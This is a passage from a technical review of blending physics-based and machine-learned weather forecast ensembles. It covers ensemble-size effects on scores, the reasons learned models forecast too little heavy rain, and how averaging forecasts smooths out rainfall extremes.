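Bonte and Vannitsem (2026), in *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts*, compared the two ECMWF ensembles over the whole globe, using 100 forecasts of 500 hPa geopotential from July to November 2025. This field describes the height of a pressure surface about 5.5 km up and shows the large waves that steer the weather. Subtracting the ensemble mean from each member gives a map of that member's departure from the mean. Fifty members give 49 independent maps, which together describe the errors that the ensemble allows for.

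Bonte and Vannitsem measured how far the two sets of patterns overlap using principal angles. An angle of 0° means that both ensembles contain the same pattern, and 90° means that a pattern in one has no counterpart in the other. All the angles start at zero because the two ensembles start from the same perturbations. Within about 50 hours they spread out evenly between 20° and 90°, so some patterns are nearly the same in both ensembles, others appear in only one, and none match exactly. The ensembles are still more like each other than like random maps with the same mix of large and small waves.

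Both ensembles also miss part of the real error. At longer ranges, the part that their patterns can reproduce is about 0.7 times the size of the full error. The squares of the reproduced and missed parts add up to the squared error, so this is about half of it. Random maps reach about 0.45, or a fifth of the squared error. Bonte and Vannitsem therefore suggest that combining the two ensembles into one with 100 members could be useful.

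These angles do not prove that the two models make different kinds of error. Fifty members are too few to cover all the ways a forecast can go wrong, so two separate sets of 50 IFS members would not overlap completely either. Bonte and Vannitsem note that the two models' ensembles may be different samples from much the same distribution. A comparison with a second set of 50 IFS members would show how much of the gap is due to sampling. The test also used versions of both systems that ECMWF replaced in May 2026.

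Even similar models can be worth combining. The best British blend gave 50% of the weight to MOGREPS-UK, 30% to IFS-ENS and 20% to AIFS-ENS. It had the lowest error, especially from day two to day five, and the best match between spread and error at every range. For longer forecasts, Sop Nkuiate and colleagues used MOGREPS-G, the Met Office's global ensemble, which was less accurate over Britain than either ECMWF ensemble. A three-way blend that included it still beat the best single model out to about eight days, where the MOGREPS-G forecasts end. From there to day 15, a blend of IFS-ENS and AIFS-ENS beat either one alone.

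### What extra members do by themselves

The simplest hybrid ensemble in daily use is the Hybrid Global Ensemble Forecast System (HGEFS), run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Its 62 members are 31 from NOAA's physics-based ensemble (GEFS) and 31 from its learned ensemble (AIGEFS). NOAA put HGEFS and AIGEFS into operation in December 2025.

AIGEFS comes from GraphCast, a learned model by Google DeepMind that NOAA trained further on its own recent analyses. Frolov, Wang and colleagues explain in *NOAA’s Project EAGLE to Accelerate AI Weather Prediction Advances* that the developers saved the network at several points during this training and built the 31 members from the saved versions. Each member also starts from one of the perturbed states that GEFS uses, so the two halves of HGEFS share their starting errors, as ECMWF's pair does.

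Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, report that HGEFS consistently beat both GEFS and AIGEFS for temperature and wind near the ground and for upper-air fields. It did better on CRPS, the RMSE of the ensemble mean, the correlation between forecast and observed departures from normal, and the match between spread and error. The main exception was hurricane intensity, where HGEFS did worse than GEFS.

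NOAA accounts differ on how good AIGEFS, the learned half of the ensemble, is by itself. In October 2025, Wang, Cui and colleagues described it as comparable to GEFS. Two months later, NOAA announced that it had 18 to 24 hours more forecast skill, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). Weighting every member equally is close to the best choice if the two halves are about equally good, but AIGEFS might deserve more than half the weight if its skill lasts about a day longer.

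HGEFS has twice as many members as GEFS or AIGEFS, which would improve its score even if the two models were the same. The formula for the CRPS shows by how much. Suppose the real weather and the members of an ensemble all behave like random draws from one distribution, and let A be the average distance between two such draws. The first term of the CRPS, the distance between members and observation, is then A on average. In the second term, each member has a distance of zero from itself, and the remaining M(M − 1) ordered pairs have an average distance of A, so the term comes to A(M − 1)/(2M). Subtracting it from A gives

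CRPS = (A/2)(1 + 1/M)

An infinitely large ensemble would have a CRPS of A/2. The CRPS is 3.2% higher than that with 31 members and 1.6% higher with 62, so doubling the ensemble lowers it by about 1.6%. The squared error of the ensemble mean changes by the same factor, so its RMSE falls by about 0.8%. Adding an unlimited number of GEFS members would improve the CRPS by only about 3%.

Any improvement much above 1.6% must therefore come from something other than the number of members, most likely the difference between the two models. Comparing HGEFS with a 62-member version of AIGEFS would separate the two effects with little computing. According to Wang, Cui and colleagues, an AIGEFS forecast takes about 9% of the computing that GEFS needs at the same resolution. Their summary compares HGEFS only with its two halves. The fair CRPS, which corrects for ensemble size, would also separate the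 effects without any new forecasts.

The diversity term includes both sources of gain. Two sets of 31 members from the same model differ at random, and that difference alone produces the 1.6% gain. Some of the gain in the British results also comes from random differences. With only 18 members, MOGREPS-UK scores about 5.6% worse than it would with an unlimited number, while AIFS-ENS, with 50 members, scores 2% worse. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues did not adjust for ensemble size, so their scores understate the lead of MOGREPS-UK.

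Sampling noise in a blend adds up like the error variance of an average, with each ensemble's 1/M multiplied by the square of its weight. For the 80/20 blend, that is 0.64/18 + 0.04/50, or 3.6%, compared with 1/18, or 5.6%, for MOGREPS-UK alone. So about two percentage points of the blend's gain over MOGREPS-UK probably came from having more members, which would be about a third of the gain in the 6% example. These figures are rough because the 18 members come from six successive runs, three from each, and are not truly independent.

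HGEFS has 62 members, but NOAA's October 2025 inventory of its public files, *Hybrid GFS Ensemble Products*, lists only the ensemble mean and spread, for forecasts up to ten days ahead. The mean and spread describe temperature forecasts reasonably well, because temperatures often roughly follow a bell curve, but they are much less useful for rain. A mean of 4 mm could come from 62 members that all have about 4 mm, or from six with about 40 mm and 56 with almost none. The spread would distinguish these two cases, but finding the chance of more than 30 mm requires counting the members above that amount.

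*Service Change Notice 26-60* (Levit, 2026) announced that the US National Weather Service had opened public pages on 17 June with plots of how its AI systems score against observations and analyses. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* repeats the finding that the hybrid consistently beats both of the ensembles it combines.

Researchers had pooled learned and physics-based members before HGEFS. *An Ensemble of Data-Driven Weather Prediction Models for Operational Sub-Seasonal Forecasting* (Weyn, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a 100-member learned ensemble built at Microsoft for forecasts up to four weeks ahead. The team used five networks with different designs and ran each from 20 of the starting states in ECMWF's extended-range ensemble. They tested the learned ensemble on forecasts from the second half of 2023, both alone and combined with ECMWF's 100 members.

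For temperature near the ground, the CRPS of the learned ensemble was 17% better than that of the raw ECMWF forecasts in week one and 4% better in week four. But before ECMWF issues its extended-range forecasts, it subtracts the average error that the model made at the same time of year over the previous 20 years. This correction improved ECMWF's ensemble by about 3% in week four. The learned ensemble gained much less from the same correction, so most of its apparent lead in week four was due to bias in the raw ECMWF forecasts.

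The combined 200-member ensemble had a slightly better CRPS than the corrected ECMWF ensemble at every range. Doubling an ensemble from 100 to 200 members improves the score by about 0.5% on its own, so a small improvement is weak evidence that the models complement each other. The rank histogram gives better evidence. It shows how often the observation falls in each position when ranked among the members, and it is flat if the ensemble is well calibrated. In week four, the observation fell outside the learned ensemble's range too often, while the combined ensemble's histogram was nearly flat. In week one, however, the combined ensemble's spread was about 10% larger than its error, which is the underconfidence that pooling tends to produce.

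### Weights that follow the weather

All these blends used the same weights everywhere on the map and on every day of the test, whereas TaiJi varies its weights with location, forecast range and initial weather. Wang and colleagues trained it on forecasts that started in 2018, used those from 2019 to decide when to stop training, and tested it on those from 2020. They trained a separate network for each of eight variables, which took about 16 hours in total on a consumer graphics card. Each network starts as a plain average of the forecasts and learns how to adjust the weights during training.

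TaiJi had the lowest RMSE for all eight variables at nearly every range from 12 hours to 10 days. Its average error over 2020 was lower than every member's almost everywhere on the globe, for both temperature near the ground and 500 hPa geopotential. The grid points in this test are 1.5° apart, about 165 km at the equator, so the results concern broad weather patterns rather than the temperature in a particular town, which the British and Australian tests measured.

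The learned weights depend strongly on forecast range. GraphCast has more than half the weight at first, and its share then falls steadily. The IFS-ENS mean has the lowest weight at the shortest range and the highest at day ten. FuXi has a fairly high weight throughout, and HRES has the lowest weight overall. The weights roughly follow each forecast's accuracy at each range.

For wind, the weights also vary with latitude and season. Learned models get more weight in the tropics and physics-based models get more toward the poles, and the weight on learned models rises in the summer hemisphere. Wang and colleagues suggest that physics-based models, which solve the equations of motion, suit the large, well-organised weather systems of middle and high latitudes, but that their approximations matter more in the tropics, where thunderstorms drive much of the weather. They offer this as the simplest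 explanation, not a proven cause. The weights also depend on how closely the forecasts' errors are related, so they do not measure accuracy alone.

Wang and colleagues trained several altered versions of TaiJi to find out which of its parts matter. The table gives the RMSE of four of them for three variables, averaged over all ranges.

| Version of TaiJi | Temperature near the ground (°C) | Sea-level pressure (hPa) | West–east wind at 10 m (m/s) |
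|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 1.20 | 2.73 | 1.98 |
| Weights only between 0 and 1 | 1.26 | 2.87 | 2.08 |
| No added correction | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.11 |
| Each forecast corrected before weighting | 1.18 | 2.70 | 1.95 |

Limiting the weights to between 0 and 1 raised the error by about 5% for all eight variables, and removing the added correction raised it by 6 to 8%. An ordinary weighted average cannot remove an error that all five forecasts share, such as making a low-pressure system too shallow. Negative weights, weights above one and the added correction each allow the network to predict values outside the range of the five forecasts, and the results suggest that this is often necessary.

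Correcting each forecast before weighting, rather than after, lowered the error for every variable, by between 0.5% and 3%. Wang and colleagues corrected after weighting in the main version because the weights are easier to interpret that way. They describe correcting first as the most promising improvement for future work.

For the gridded fields, Wang and colleagues compare TaiJi with each of its members but not with a plain average of the five forecasts or with fixed weights. They compare it with equal weights only for tropical cyclone tracks. Equal weights are often hard to beat, and removing the correction worsened the forecasts more than restricting the weights did. A plain average with a good bias correction might therefore have achieved much of the same gain. Without that test, it is unclear how much TaiJi gains from adapting to the weather.

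Scoring forecasts against ERA5 also favours TaiJi. The IFS forecasts start from ECMWF's operational analysis, which differs from ERA5, so they have an error even at the start. Wang and colleagues note that this inflates the short-range errors of the IFS forecasts, particularly for temperature over land. TaiJi trains against ERA5 and can learn to remove these differences, which improves its score without necessarily bringing the forecast closer to measured temperatures. Scores against station measurements would show how much of the improvement is real.

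TaiJi's network sets its weights from the ERA5 state at the start of each forecast, but ERA5 becomes available only several days later, so a weather centre making daily forecasts would also have to replace it with an operational analysis. That might make the forecasts worse, since the first version of AIFS lost a lot of accuracy when ECMWF ran it from upgraded analyses. Retraining TaiJi on the centre's operational analyses would take little computing, but the centre would first need about a year of forecasts from all five models.

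## Why do learned models forecast too little heavy rain?

Learned models do well on temperature and wind, the variables in most tests of blended forecasts. But learned models often forecast too much light rain and too little heavy rain, as two studies of the Indian summer monsoon show.

Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, compared day-ahead rainfall forecasts from GraphCast, AIFS and GenCast with India's rain gauges. The forecast totals for the whole country followed the observed totals closely through the season but were slightly too high, possibly because gauges catch too little rain. In the four regions they examined, however, the models forecast too much weak rain and too little moderate and strong rain. GraphCast had the largest shortfall in extreme rain, and AIFS came closest to the gauges.

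*GraphCast Skill and Systematic Biases in Indian Summer Monsoon Forecasts* (Luitel, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast's forecasts for four monsoon seasons (2021 to 2024) with IMERG, NASA's satellite-based rainfall record. Averaged over the whole monsoon region, the forecasts were only 0.15 to 0.36 mm a day too dry. But the 95th percentile of daily rainfall, the amount that one day in twenty exceeds, was about 20 mm in the forecasts and 29 mm in the satellite data. Days with close to 100 mm supplied a noticeable share of the season's rain in the satellite data and almost none in the forecasts.

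Learned models forecast too little heavy rain mainly because of the error measure that training minimises, the rainfall data they learn from, their coarse grids and the rarity of extreme events. Most studies measure the combined effect of these causes, so separating them takes some care.

### Why a moderate forecast scores best

Suppose there is a 40% chance of 50 mm of rain tomorrow, and otherwise it will stay dry. A forecast of f mm has an expected squared error of

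0.4(50 − f)² + 0.6f²

The expected squared error is lowest, at 600, when f = 20 mm, the average of the possible outcomes given what is known today (the conditional mean). It is 1,000 for a dry forecast and 1,500 for a forecast of 50 mm. The expected absolute error is lowest at the median, which is zero here, so a model trained to minimize either error would not forecast 50 mm.

Suppose 100 days each have a 40% chance of 50 mm of rain and otherwise stay dry. A network trained on squared error forecasts the average, 20 mm, every day. If 40 of the days bring 50 mm, the forecast total of 2,000 mm is exactly right, but the network never forecasts heavy rain and forecasts rain on the 60 dry days. Training on squared error therefore causes both the excess of light rain and the shortage of heavy rain without changing the average, which is the pattern in GraphCast's monsoon forecasts. The network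 would forecast more than 30 mm only if the chance of 50 mm rose above 60%.

The chance of heavy rain at one spot is often low even when a storm is almost certain, because nobody knows exactly where it will hit. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) describes how squared error penalizes a misplaced storm twice, once for the rain the forecast missed and once for the rain that didn't fall. If 50 mm falls in one grid box and the forecast puts it in the next, the squared errors add up to 5,000. A forecast of no storm scores 2,500, and a blurred forecast of 25 mm in each box has the lowest error of the three, at 1,250.

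The same work treats the true value as a random variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the forecast as another with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the truth. The mean squared error is then 1 + σ² − 2ρσ, which is lowest when σ = ρ, so the forecast with the lowest error has departures from normal that are typically ρ times as large as the real ones. At ρ = 0.5, a forecast that varies as much as the real weather has an error of 1, the same as forecasting the average every day, while one that varies half as much has an error of 0.75. Small features such as showers become unpredictable sooner than large ones such as depressions, so they fade from the forecast first, and the forecast becomes blurrier at longer lead times.

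A model can therefore have the lowest average error and still give poor warnings of extreme rain. In one study that Messori and colleagues reviewed, GraphCast had the lowest RMSE for rainfall over Bangladesh one to three days ahead, but for extreme rain it had a lower CSI and more false alarms than the physics-based models of ECMWF and NOAA.

GraphCast's monsoon forecasts only partly fit this explanation. Over the Western Ghats, the mountains along India's west coast, peak rainfall was 15–20% too low one day ahead and 25–30% too low three days ahead, as expected if blur grows with lead time. But the 95th percentile for the whole region was already too low one day ahead, when storms are easiest to place, and hardly changed by the third day. Luitel and colleagues attribute the shortage to smoothing. That may explain much of it, because tropical showers can be hard to place even a day ahead,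 but the pattern suggests that something else contributes too.

Models trained to produce a distribution, such as GenCast, do not blur in this way. Gupta and colleagues found that GenCast's wind and temperature fields had nearly as much fine detail as ERA5, while most of the other models had too little. GenCast still forecast too little extreme rain over India, and blur is unlikely to be the reason.

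Running a blurred model many times is a weaker remedy, because the network still smooths each forecast. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) built a 50-member ensemble from each of three single-forecast models by slightly altering the starting conditions. They tested four ways of doing this on the 2022 floods in Pakistan, a heatwave in China and a set of global thresholds. The ensembles came closer to IFS-ENS and AIFS-ENS but did not match them, and they captured extreme temperatures better than extreme rain. The choice of model mattered more than the kind of alteration.

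### Training on rain that is too light

ERA5's temperatures and winds stay close to observations, but its rain comes mainly from the approximate rain schemes of its physics-based model, with little direct input from rainfall measurements. Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues (2026), in *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model*, summarise the errors in this rain. In the tropics, it rains about twice as often in ERA5 as in several satellite products, and at the wrong time of day. ERA5's rain from large clusters of tropical thunderstorms, which bring more than half of tropical rain, is 25–34% too low. Over Indonesia and the surrounding seas, the 99th percentile of rainfall in ERA5 is less than half the satellite value.

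ERA5 contains too little heavy rain, so a network that copied it perfectly would forecast too little as well. The rainfall distributions of GraphCast, AIFS and GenCast over India were close to ERA5's, so these models reproduced the shortage in their training data.

Schmitt and colleagues tested this by retraining the CRPS-trained version of AIFS with IMERG rainfall instead of ERA5 rainfall. They kept the network design, the loss and the other ERA5 variables the same, so the rainfall data should account for most of any difference between the two models. They call the new model Laxmi.

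Laxmi forecast days with more than 50 mm about 68% as often as the satellite recorded them, compared with about 30% for the version trained on ERA5 rain. Above 100 mm, the figure was 38% for Laxmi and 4% for a version of AIFS trained on ERA5 rain with squared error. These frequency biases don't show whether the rain was in the right place, but accuracy scores also improved. Laxmi's CRPS was 19% better than that of the ERA5-trained version one day ahead and 3% better ten days ahead. The ratio of spread to error rose from 0.50 to 0.83, so the ensemble was much less overconfident.

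Above 50 mm, changing the rainfall data removed a little more than half of the shortage. This is the best evidence that ERA5 is a major cause, but the result probably overstates the benefit of the change. Schmitt and colleagues scored all the models against IMERG, a satellite dataset with errors of its own. Scoring against IMERG favours Laxmi, which was trained on it, just as scoring against ERA5 favours TaiJi. A test against rain gauges would give a fairer estimate.

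Mixing two data sources may cause part of the remaining shortage. ERA5 may place a storm some distance from the real one, so its humidity and rising air don't always match the satellite's rain. This adds to the network's uncertainty about where the rain falls.

### Averages over large grid boxes

Most learned global models use grid boxes about 28 km wide, and each rainfall value is an average over the whole box. If a thunderstorm drops 100 mm on 100 square kilometres and the rest of the box stays dry, the average is only about 13 mm, so even a perfect forecast for the box would be far below the rainfall under the storm.

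In the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024, weather stations recorded far more rain than ERA5 shows. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, report 144 mm in 24 hours at Dubai Airport and 259.5 mm at the wettest station, reportedly a national record. In ERA5, the average over a 100 by 100 km area around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, according to Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*. The periods differ, but most of the gap comes from averaging over a large area and from errors in ERA5.

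Some physics-based models have much finer grids. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) compares GraphCast with HRRR, an American model whose 3 km grid boxes let it simulate thunderstorms directly instead of estimating their effects. About 65 HRRR boxes fit into one of GraphCast's.

Box averaging cannot explain the shortage that Schmitt and colleagues measured, because they compared forecasts and satellite data on the same 0.25° grid. A coarse grid may still worsen forecasts by failing to represent the processes that produce the rain. Laxmi, at about 25 km, was more accurate than a similar satellite-trained model at about 100 km, even after the researchers averaged its forecasts to the coarser grid. But the gain was largest five to twelve days ahead, when small-scale detail should matter least, so they conclude that resolution alone doesn't explain it. The review by Messori and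 colleagues includes a 6 km regional learned model that forecast extreme rain from atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air) better than both its 31 km global parent and the IFS.

Coarse time steps also hide extremes. Most learned models give rainfall totals for six hours, so a cloudburst of 60 mm in one hour looks the same as steady rain of 10 mm an hour. This does not affect daily totals, but it matters for flash floods.

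### Events beyond the training record

Extreme rain is rare, so training includes few examples of it, and they add little to the total error that training reduces. Some events have no precedent in the training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested learned models on such events, using temperature and wind. They left out rain because of ERA5's biases, so their results are only indirect evidence about rainfall.

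Zhang and colleagues found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017 for each calendar month at each grid point on land outside Antarctica. In 2020, the weather broke these records in 162,751 cases of heat, 32,991 of cold and 53,345 of wind, where each case is one grid point at one time. The team then compared the physics-based HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi.

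Over all cases in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES on temperature at most forecast ranges, and all three learned models beat it on wind. On record-breaking cases alone, HRES beat all three for heat, cold and wind at almost every range. The 2018 results showed the same pattern. The learned models forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near that record. They also tended to miss the same records, so adding a second learned model of this type to a blend would help little in forecasting them.

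Zhang and colleagues see this as a failure to extrapolate. But all three models produce a single, smoothed forecast, so the results could also reflect the training target. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that even an ideal forecast of the mean will be too low on days chosen because they turned out to be extreme. Suppose temperatures are normally distributed around an ideal forecast of 38 °C, with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the old record is 40 °C. On the 16% of such days that break the record, the temperature averages about 41 °C, so the forecast is 3 °C too low. On days that beat the record by at least 2 °C, it is nearly 5 °C too low. The error therefore grows with the margin even when the forecast of the mean is ideal.

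This does not fully explain why HRES did better, because a random member of an ideal ensemble would also average 38 °C on those days. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that HRES was warmer than the IFS ensemble mean in more than 80% of record heat cases. They attribute this to HRES being a single simulation, which doesn't shrink toward the mean, rather than to greater skill. But a random member would be above the mean only about half the time, so HRES must have had extra information or a tendency to run warmer.

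Zhang and colleagues also tried to compensate for smoothing by shifting all the forecasts up or down by a multiple of their usual variability, so that even a smooth forecast could pass the record as often as needed. HRES still had fewer false alarms for the same share of records caught. However, a 2026 study by Biegert and colleagues, which Van Velthoven and colleagues cite, found that after the same statistical recalibration of every forecast, the learned models often contained more information about extremes than HRES did.

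Comparing ensembles with ensembles avoids much of this dispute. Wessel and colleagues tested two learned ensembles, Google's WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, against IFS-ENS on heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, the learned ensembles' Brier scores for record heat were 24% and 21% better than IFS-ENS's. Depending on the forecast range, IFS-ENS missed 39–45% of records, meaning that the record was hotter than every member, while WeatherNext 2 missed 9–17% and GenCast 11–21%. The gap was narrower against weather stations, where the learned ensembles missed about half of the records and IFS-ENS missed 62–63%. Correcting IFS-ENS with EMOS cut its misses on the gridded data to 9–16%, so much of its weakness came from correctable bias and too little spread.

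Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles, also on 2022, and raised the threshold step by step beyond the old records. For heat and cold, the learned ensembles beat IFS-ENS at almost every forecast range and margin above the record when ERA5 was used as the truth. For wind, their lead faded at larger margins and longer ranges. Rankings in both studies depended partly on which data were used as the truth. Still, the two studies make it hard to argue that learned models are generally unable to forecast records. Both cover only one year and do not include rain, and Wessel and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to extreme rainfall.

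The Dubai storm is the best-known case of a learned model forecasting unprecedented rain. The area's average rainfall in ERA5 was 60 mm, almost twice the highest value there in the training data, 33 mm. Sun and colleagues found that GraphCast exceeded that maximum, forecasting a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. FuXi forecast the right time and place five days ahead but stayed below 33 mm. AIFS also forecast the event up to eight days ahead, according to Messori and colleagues, and ECMWF's physics-based model forecast it fairly well.

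GraphCast produces single, smoothed forecasts, but it could still succeed here because a mean forecast can be extreme if nearly all the likely outcomes are extreme. A large, predictable low-pressure system brought the rain, and averaging over 100 km removed most of the uncertainty about its exact position.

Sun and colleagues explain the forecast by what they call translocation, or learning from similar storms in other places. Rain this heavy was new to Dubai, but the training data contained many storms of the same type between 20°N and 50°N with as much rain or more. They also found that starting conditions from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific influenced GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai six hours later. This makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that the network applied what it learned in one region to another. A direct test would require retraining GraphCast without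 the similar storms, which the researchers considered too expensive.

Translocation does not help with storms that are extreme for the whole hemisphere. Sun and colleagues looked at five of the heaviest storms of this type from 2020 to 2023, each with more than 90 mm of rain in 12 hours, and GraphCast forecast them poorly five days ahead. They attribute the poor forecasts to the scarcity of examples and to "spectral bias", the tendency of neural networks to learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail. More examples would not necessarily correct spectral bias.

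Messori and colleagues report a similar result for the July 2021 rainfall in Henan, China, which broke the national one-hour record. GraphCast and FuXi captured the large-scale weather behind it, and GraphCast placed the rain better than HRES. But GraphCast's total was too low even when the forecast started as the rain began, and HRES's total was closer to the observed amount.

### Physics-based models fall short too

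Physics-based models also forecast heavy rain too rarely. In the comparison by Schmitt and colleagues, IFS-ENS forecast days with more than 50 mm about 30% as often as the satellite recorded them, no better than the learned model trained on ERA5 rain. It forecast days with more than 100 mm only 17% as often as the satellite recorded them. The IFS estimates rain from thunderstorms much as the older version used to produce ERA5 did, so the two have related faults. The May 2026 IFS upgrade is unlikely to have closed the gap, because it shifted rain slightly toward lighter amounts. Finer grids don't remove the problem. In a study over China that Messori and colleagues reviewed, both HRES and a learned model refined to 1 km underestimated the most intense rain.

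The physics-based IFS-ENS does have an advantage above 300 mm a day, where it forecast about 10% of the observed number of events and Laxmi forecast none. Schmitt and colleagues also compared the ensembles on ten tropical storms that made landfall in India between March 2024 and September 2025. For 150 mm of rain, Laxmi had the best Brier score in seven storms, IFS-ENS in two and the ERA5-trained AIFS in one. For 250 mm, Laxmi and IFS-ENS were each best in five, and the ERA5-trained AIFS in none. Ten storms are too few to rank Laxmi and IFS-ENS with confidence.

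## When does combining forecasts weaken heavy rain?

Physics-based and learned models both tend to forecast heavy rain too rarely, and combining them can make this bias worse. Averaging two rain maps loses peaks that each map had. Pooling the members of both ensembles keeps every peak, but it can give an extreme a lower probability than the better ensemble gave it. Combining helps when one model forecasts too much heavy rain and the other too little.

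### Opposite biases cancel, shared biases stay

The bias of a weighted average is the weighted average of the models' biases. If one model is 6 mm too wet on average and another is 2 mm too dry, equal weights leave a bias of +2 mm, and a 25% weight on the wet model removes the bias. But if the models are 6 mm and 2 mm too dry, every average with positive weights is between 2 mm and 6 mm too dry. The correlation between the models' daily errors affects how much averaging reduces random errors, but it does not affect the bias.

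When models are combined, their errors in forecasting low-level jets over the South China Sea can offset each other. These jets are bands of strong wind near the surface that can carry moist air toward the coast and feed heavy rain there. Messori and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Li and Du in which Pangu-Weather made the jets too weak and too small, while ECMWF's physics-based model made them too strong and too large. Combining the two models took advantage of these opposite biases. Pangu-Weather had the lower RMSE for wind in that region, so a forecaster who chose the model with the better score would have kept jets that were too weak. This result is for wind, though, and averaging two rain maps does not calculate the rain that a corrected jet would produce.

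*Global Evaluation of AI and NWP Precipitation Forecasts During Atmospheric River Events* (2026) compares two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, with GFS and GEFS, NOAA's physics-based single forecast and ensemble. GraphCast and AIFS placed the rain better, especially heavy rain and at longer ranges. They forecast too much moderate-to-heavy rain, but too little of the very heaviest rain at longer ranges. GFS and GEFS became increasingly dry at longer ranges. A combination should therefore do well on moderate-to-heavy rain, where the biases have opposite signs, but remain too dry for the heaviest rain at longer ranges, where all four forecast too little.

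Polichtchouk and colleagues compared ECMWF's physics-based IFS-ENS, its learned AIFS-ENS and their own nudged ensemble with weather stations in the Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics. All three forecast heavy rain less often than the stations recorded it. AIFS-ENS also underestimated strong winds, though it did comparatively well on temperature. For the single-forecast AIFS, *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* reports good skill between 1 and 10 mm, but a frequency bias clearly below 1 above 10 mm, meaning that it forecasts those amounts too rarely. A weighted average with positive weights can't correct a dry bias that all the forecasts share.

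A forecast can have no bias on average over all days and still be too dry on days of heavy rain. Suppose one forecast is 1 mm too wet on nine days out of ten and 9 mm too dry on the tenth, when heavy rain falls. A second forecast is 2 mm too wet on the nine days and 18 mm too dry on the tenth. Both have an overall bias of zero, so subtracting it changes nothing, and their average is still 13.5 mm too dry on the day of heavy rain. GraphCast's Indian monsoon forecasts had a similar pattern, with nearly the right average but too little rain on the wettest days.

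Measuring the bias only on days when heavy rain fell can also be misleading, because even an ideal forecast looks too dry on those days, just as it looks too cool on days of record heat. Messori and colleagues warn that scoring only such days favours models that forecast extremes too often. Frequency bias avoids this problem because it counts events over all days.

A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts if its weights add up to one and none is negative. If two models forecast 25 mm and 40 mm and 70 mm falls, the average can be at most 40 mm, with all the weight on the wetter forecast. Adding more models helps only if one of them forecasts more than 40 mm. TaiJi can go outside this range because its weights can be negative and its network adds a correction.

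### How averaging flattens peaks

Averaging the forecast maps of two models can weaken heavy rain, even if both models are unbiased. Suppose a region has four grid cells and a storm is certain to drop 100 mm on one of them. Model A puts the storm in cell 1, model B puts it in cell 2, and each is equally likely to be right.

| Forecast | Cell 1 (mm) | Cell 2 (mm) | Cells 3 and 4 (mm) | Expected squared error (mm²) |
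|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Model B | 0 | 100 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Equal average | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1,250 |
| 80% A, 20% B | 80 | 20 | 0 | 1,700 |

Model A is exactly right half the time. The other half, it is wrong by 100 mm in two of the four cells, for a mean squared error of 5,000, so its expected error is 2,500. The equal average is wrong by 50 mm in two cells whichever model is right, so its error is always 1,250. Averaging halves the expected error, but the averaged map shows 50 mm in each of two cells, when 100 mm is certain to fall in one of them and none in the other. In *Enhancing the Forecasting Capability of Multi-Model Blending Algorithms for Extreme Precipitation*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) warn that blends that weight forecasts point by point can widen the rain area and smooth the extremes.

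Unequal weights keep more of the peak. With 80% of the weight on model A, the combined map has 80 mm in cell 1, but its expected error is higher than that of the equal average, and the peak is in the wrong place half the time.

When two maps have the same mean rainfall, averaging them lowers the squared error and the variance across the map by the same amount. By the same algebra as for a pool's CRPS, the squared error of an equal average of two forecasts a and b is the mean of their squared errors minus (a − b)²/4. The variance of the averaged map is likewise the mean of the two maps' variances minus the average of (a − b)²/4 over all the cells. In the example, the variance across the four cells falls from 1,875 to 625, and this drop of 1,250 equals the improvement in squared error. With other weights, w(1 − w) replaces 1/4 in both formulas, so the two reductions are still equal.

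How much smoothing that is depends on how similar the maps are. If both have standard deviation s and the correlation between them is r, the standard deviation of their equal average is

s × √((1 + r)/2)

At r = 0.4, this is 16% smaller than s, so the average forecasts rare amounts much less often than each model does. If the values follow a bell curve, an amount that each model forecasts once in 100 cases appears in the average only about once in 370. The table gives the frequency bias of the average for amounts of different rarity, assuming that each model alone forecasts them as often as they occur.

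| Correlation between the two maps | Loss of standard deviation | 1-in-20 amount | 1-in-100 amount | 1-in-1,000 amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5% | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 16% | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 0.0 | 29% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.006 |

Rain has a longer upper tail than a bell curve, so averaging forecasts reduces heavy rain less often than a bell curve would suggest, though the loss is still severe. Wang, Cao and colleagues describe rain with a gamma distribution, and the exponential distribution, the simplest of that family, gives a rough idea of the difference. The average of two unrelated exponential forecasts reaches a 1-in-100 amount about a tenth as often as each model does, compared with a twentieth for the bell curve.

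Averaging more models weakens heavy rain further. If five forecasts each follow a bell curve and every pair has a correlation of 0.4, their average reaches a 1-in-100 amount only about 6% as often as it should. The mean of a 50-member ensemble is even smoother, so forecasters don't use it to warn of heavy rain.

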